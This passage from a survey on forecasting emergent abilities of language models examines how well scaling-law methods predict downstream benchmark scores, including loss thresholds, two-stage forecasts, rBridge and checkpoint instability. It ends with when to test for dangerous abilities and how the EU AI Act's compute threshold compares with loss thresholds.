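Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the full set of 46 tasks. Scores followed a simple curve on only 18 of them (39%), meaning that they lay close to a straight line once the loss was transformed, for example by an exponential. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or shot up in a way that is hard to extrapolate.

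The 39% figure depends on which models the researchers looked at. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed a trend in the first collection of models but not in the second, whose losses covered a narrower range that hid the trend. Some of the other tasks could likewise appear trendless because no model in the sample had started to learn them.

Small differences in set-up also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one collection of models but followed a clean curve in the other, which was tested with more answer options. Even the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on computer code. Lourie and colleagues conclude that forecasters must check for a predictable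 trend in their own setting before relying on one.

#### Forecasting a much larger model

The longest extrapolation is Meta's forecast for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Meta's researchers first fitted a line relating training compute to the loss on correct answers, using models trained with at most 10²² operations. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. They show the result for just one benchmark, ARC Challenge, where the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score, and they give no figure for the error.

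The planned model used 3,800 times as much compute as any model in the first fit. The second fit required less extrapolation because it also included Llama 2 models, which Meta had trained earlier with more compute, a different tokenizer and different text. Those models provided data on how accuracy rises as loss falls. This data would be unavailable for an ability that no existing model has.

Meta's forecast uses task loss instead of pretraining loss as an intermediate step. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) does the same, predicting task loss from model size and training tokens as separate variables. Using total compute alone gave a worse fit on every task. It also generally gave worse predictions for the larger target models, though not on the two ARC tests. This is probably because models trained with equal compute can have different losses.

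Chen and colleagues' method, FLP, predicts performance in two steps, according to Berti and colleagues. It extrapolates pretraining loss from smaller models, then uses regression to predict performance from that loss, including beyond known emergence thresholds. A second version, FLP-M, handles training text from several sources and replaces the regression with a small neural network. A separate loss for each source could help, because one average hides large differences between kinds of text. But regression can only estimate how fast scores rise from models whose scores have already begun to rise.

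#### Two stages mean two sources of error

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared two-stage forecasts, which predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, with curves that predict accuracy directly from compute. The researchers fitted both to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested them on larger ones. The two-stage curves often matched the smaller models better but predicted the larger ones worse. The researchers attribute this to the second stage amplifying errors in the predicted loss.

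The first stage also becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates, as *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* showed when it tested Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the relationship between loss and performance is inconsistent across models with different sizes and learning-rate schedules. If the objection is right, even a perfect prediction of loss would leave some uncertainty about the score, and the shared curves that Du and colleagues found would be less general than they appear.

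### How much a small error matters

Even when the threshold is known, a small mistake about its value can translate into a large mistake about model size. The earlier formula for the size threshold, N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α), shows why. The difference η − L∞ is the part of the loss due to limited model size when a model reaches the threshold. Call it s. If the true threshold is lower than assumed by δ, the required number of parameters is multiplied by

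[s / (s − δ)]^(1/α)

The table uses Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, including α = 0.34, and a threshold 0.02 nats lower than assumed.

| Size term s | Parameters expected | Parameters actually needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.5 billion | 1.8 billion | 22% |
| 0.11 | 31 billion | 56 billion | 80% |
| 0.05 | 320 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4.5 times |

The number of training tokens is fixed in each row, so compute rises by the same factor as size. The largest model is affected most because its loss is already close to the lowest that any model could reach with that amount of text. If the threshold in the last row were 0.05 nats lower than assumed, no model would be large enough to reach it.

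The problem is less severe when text and parameters grow together at the efficient ratio. By the same constants, reaching a threshold of 2.18 instead of 2.20 then requires about 30% more compute. But at a loss of 1.82, roughly that of a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, lowering the loss by another 0.02 nats requires about three times as much compute.

Errors this large are realistic. The 0.7% error in the loss forecasts by Gadre and colleagues would be 0.015 nats at a predicted loss of 2.2. The threshold is even less certain, since Du and colleagues give it only as "about 2.2". If it is between 2.15 and 2.25, the 1.5 billion parameters in the first row could be anything from about 1 billion to 2.5 billion.

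### Looking for a threshold that no model has crossed

Suppose every existing model has a loss above 2.3 and scores 25% on a four-option test, which is what guessing would score. The threshold formula with η at 2.2, the same formula with η at 1.9, and a flat line with no threshold all fit these results perfectly. Testing more models with losses above 2.3 wouldn't show which is right. Predicting accuracy directly from compute wouldn't help either, because the fit would use the same flat scores.

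Researchers therefore look for a measure that changes while the score is flat. On tasks with written answers, PassUntil can provide one by counting very rare successes. Task loss may be another, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it can fall smoothly while accuracy stays low. But that smooth fall doesn't show at what loss accuracy will start to rise, so researchers still have to find that threshold. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* also argues that loss on the answers is hard to predict and can itself show emergence.

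#### Separating easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo turned their finding that gains on some questions offset losses on others into a forecasting method, which they call Slice-and-Sandwich. They sort a test's questions into easy, medium and hard thirds and score each one by −(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct option relative to the other options. The forecast then goes as follows:

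1. Using only models below the emergence threshold, fit one curve of score against training compute for the easy questions and another for the hard ones.
2. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them.
3. Convert the result to accuracy, using a straight line fitted to the same models.

On MMLU, the forecast captured the steep rise in accuracy, but an S-shaped curve fitted directly to the accuracy scores missed it. On an arithmetic test, both forecasts were reasonable, but the S-shaped curve missed the acceleration.

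These forecasts benefited from hindsight. Wu and Lo identified each threshold by hand from a plot that included the larger models, so they knew which models to leave out of the fit. They also saw the patterns before choosing a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a second-degree one for hard questions. Scores on the easy questions begin their final rise at about the threshold, so a forecaster whose models all fell well short of it would see only the decline, and a fifth-degree polynomial fitted to those scores could take almost any path beyond them.

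A fairer test would fix the curves in advance and forecast scores on a task that nobody has yet tested on larger models. The method is also limited to multiple-choice tests for now, and because it plots scores against compute, it does not give a loss threshold.

#### Fine-tuning small models

According to Berti and colleagues' summary, Snell and colleagues fine-tune smaller models on the task and observe how far this moves the emergence threshold. If the threshold moves regularly with the amount of fine-tuning, researchers could estimate where it would be without any.

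Meta's results with Llama 3 suggest that such training can have a large effect on small models. In the last phase of pretraining, the company tried adding the training problems from GSM8K. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on held-out GSM8K problems by 24.0% but barely changed the 405-billion-parameter model's score. Meta's researchers infer that the large model already reasoned well enough without the added problems.

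Fine-tuning can also teach a small model something that a larger one would not learn from ordinary text. In that case, success after fine-tuning would not be a sign that the ability is about to emerge from pretraining alone.

#### Measuring loss on a stronger model's reasoning

In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) used small models to predict larger models' scores on reasoning tests. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy was noisy and trended downwards with further training, while larger models steadily improved.

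In the rBridge method, one of the most capable models available writes out its reasoning for each problem. The method then measures a small model's loss on that reasoning, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model was more confident about. Patel and colleagues later used expert solutions in a similar way.

The researchers saved a 1-billion-parameter and a 13-billion-parameter model at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. They tested how well measurements of the small model predicted the large one's scores. One measurement was the small model's accuracy after fine-tuning, an idea they took from Snell and colleagues. The table averages the errors over the four tests on which they tried every method.

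| Measurement of the small model | Average error in the large model's score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.4 points |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 5.1 points |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 4.1 points |
| Loss on the stronger model's reasoning | 1.5 points |
| The same, with weighted tokens (rBridge) | 1.4 points |

Almost all the improvement comes from replacing the benchmark's answers with written reasoning, and the weighting adds little. The poor result for fine-tuning is only weak evidence against Snell and colleagues, because their method tracks how the threshold moves rather than predicting directly from fine-tuned accuracy.

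Each time, the researchers fitted a curve to about 12 of the 15 points and predicted the remaining three. They already had the large model and most of its scores, so they were not forecasting an unseen ability. They came closer to a true forecast when they fitted a curve to models trained on one corpus and used it to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. For this prediction, they needed only a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the new corpus. The errors ranged from 0.04 points on GSM8K to 9.7 on CommonsenseQA. But the first 7-billion-parameter model already scored 10.5% on GSM8K, so the ability was not new at that size.

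The method also requires a model that can already reason through most of the problems, so it suits a small company trying to catch up with the leading developers. For an ability that no model has yet, human experts would have to write the solutions.

#### Scores that fluctuate between checkpoints

It may take time to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, because its scores can fluctuate during training. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and code. Scores generally improved over training but fluctuated between checkpoints in every task category except translation. The models' answers to many questions switched between right and wrong until late in training. Larger models were not reliably more stable.

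Over the last fifth of training, the 13-billion-parameter model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.1 points on exam questions and 2.9 points on other multiple-choice questions. If scores near chance fluctuated as much as the exam scores did, a single checkpoint would have to score about 29% on a four-option test to stand out from guessing. In the earlier straight-line illustration, a model reaches 29% when its loss is about 0.05 nats below the threshold.

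Nishida and colleagues reduced the fluctuations by averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints or, on multiple-choice tasks, by combining the checkpoints' answers in a vote. Either method would make a threshold easier to locate after training, but during training, including older checkpoints would delay the detection of a new ability.

### Deciding when to test for dangerous abilities

Wu and Lo give writing malicious code as an example of a harmful ability that developers need to forecast. Developers can use loss to decide when to test for such an ability. If a model reaches a lower loss than any earlier model trained on the same text, it is worth repeating the tests that earlier models failed, though the loss doesn't indicate which ones the new model will pass. The early-warning methods each start from a chosen task, so they would miss an ability that nobody thought to test for.

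Training a small model for a long time can reveal a threshold before a larger model reaches it, but only if the small model can reach that loss. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can never reach a loss below about 2.0. To match the loss of 1.82 from the earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 120 trillion tokens and 40% more compute than the 400-billion-parameter model. The first model to reach a new low in loss is therefore likely to be a developer's most expensive one, and the developer has to test that model's checkpoints.

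Tests at fixed steps in loss would also become too infrequent, because each step takes a much larger increase in compute at low losses, and a lot could change between tests. Testing should also continue after the loss levels off. Berti and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues in which OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept improving on maths, code and common-sense questions long after its pretraining loss had converged. The last phase of pretraining needs its own tests because developers may change the training text then, as Meta did with Llama 3. Post-training can raise scores again without any change in pretraining loss.

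#### Compute thresholds in law

Regulators need a trigger that they can apply to every developer. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses training compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model and reduce any systemic risks, but can argue that the model doesn't pose any. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained with nearly four times the threshold compute.

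For models trained on the same text, a loss threshold would often pick out the same models as a compute threshold. With 10²⁵ operations, a developer could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 24 trillion tokens or a 400-billion-parameter model on 4.2 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives losses of 1.85 and 1.86 for these models. The two thresholds differ more when a developer finds a better design that reaches the same loss with less compute, because a compute threshold could miss a model that a loss threshold would catch.

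Compute has practical advantages, however. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and an operation counts the same whatever the tokenizer or training text. The Act's recitals also include fine-tuning in the total, whereas pretraining loss does not reflect later changes to the model.

To compare losses from different developers, Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on a public set of texts and correcting for vocabulary size. This would help, but the training corpus would still affect a model's abilities. A developer could also avoid crossing the regulatory threshold by training on text unlike the public set. The model would then have a higher loss on the public texts, but would not necessarily be worse at the abilities that worry regulators.

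Dangerous abilities are not known to appear at either kind of threshold. Du and colleagues caution that larger scales are not guaranteed to bring new tipping points. A further fall in loss is a good reason to repeat the tests, but it may not change any of the results.
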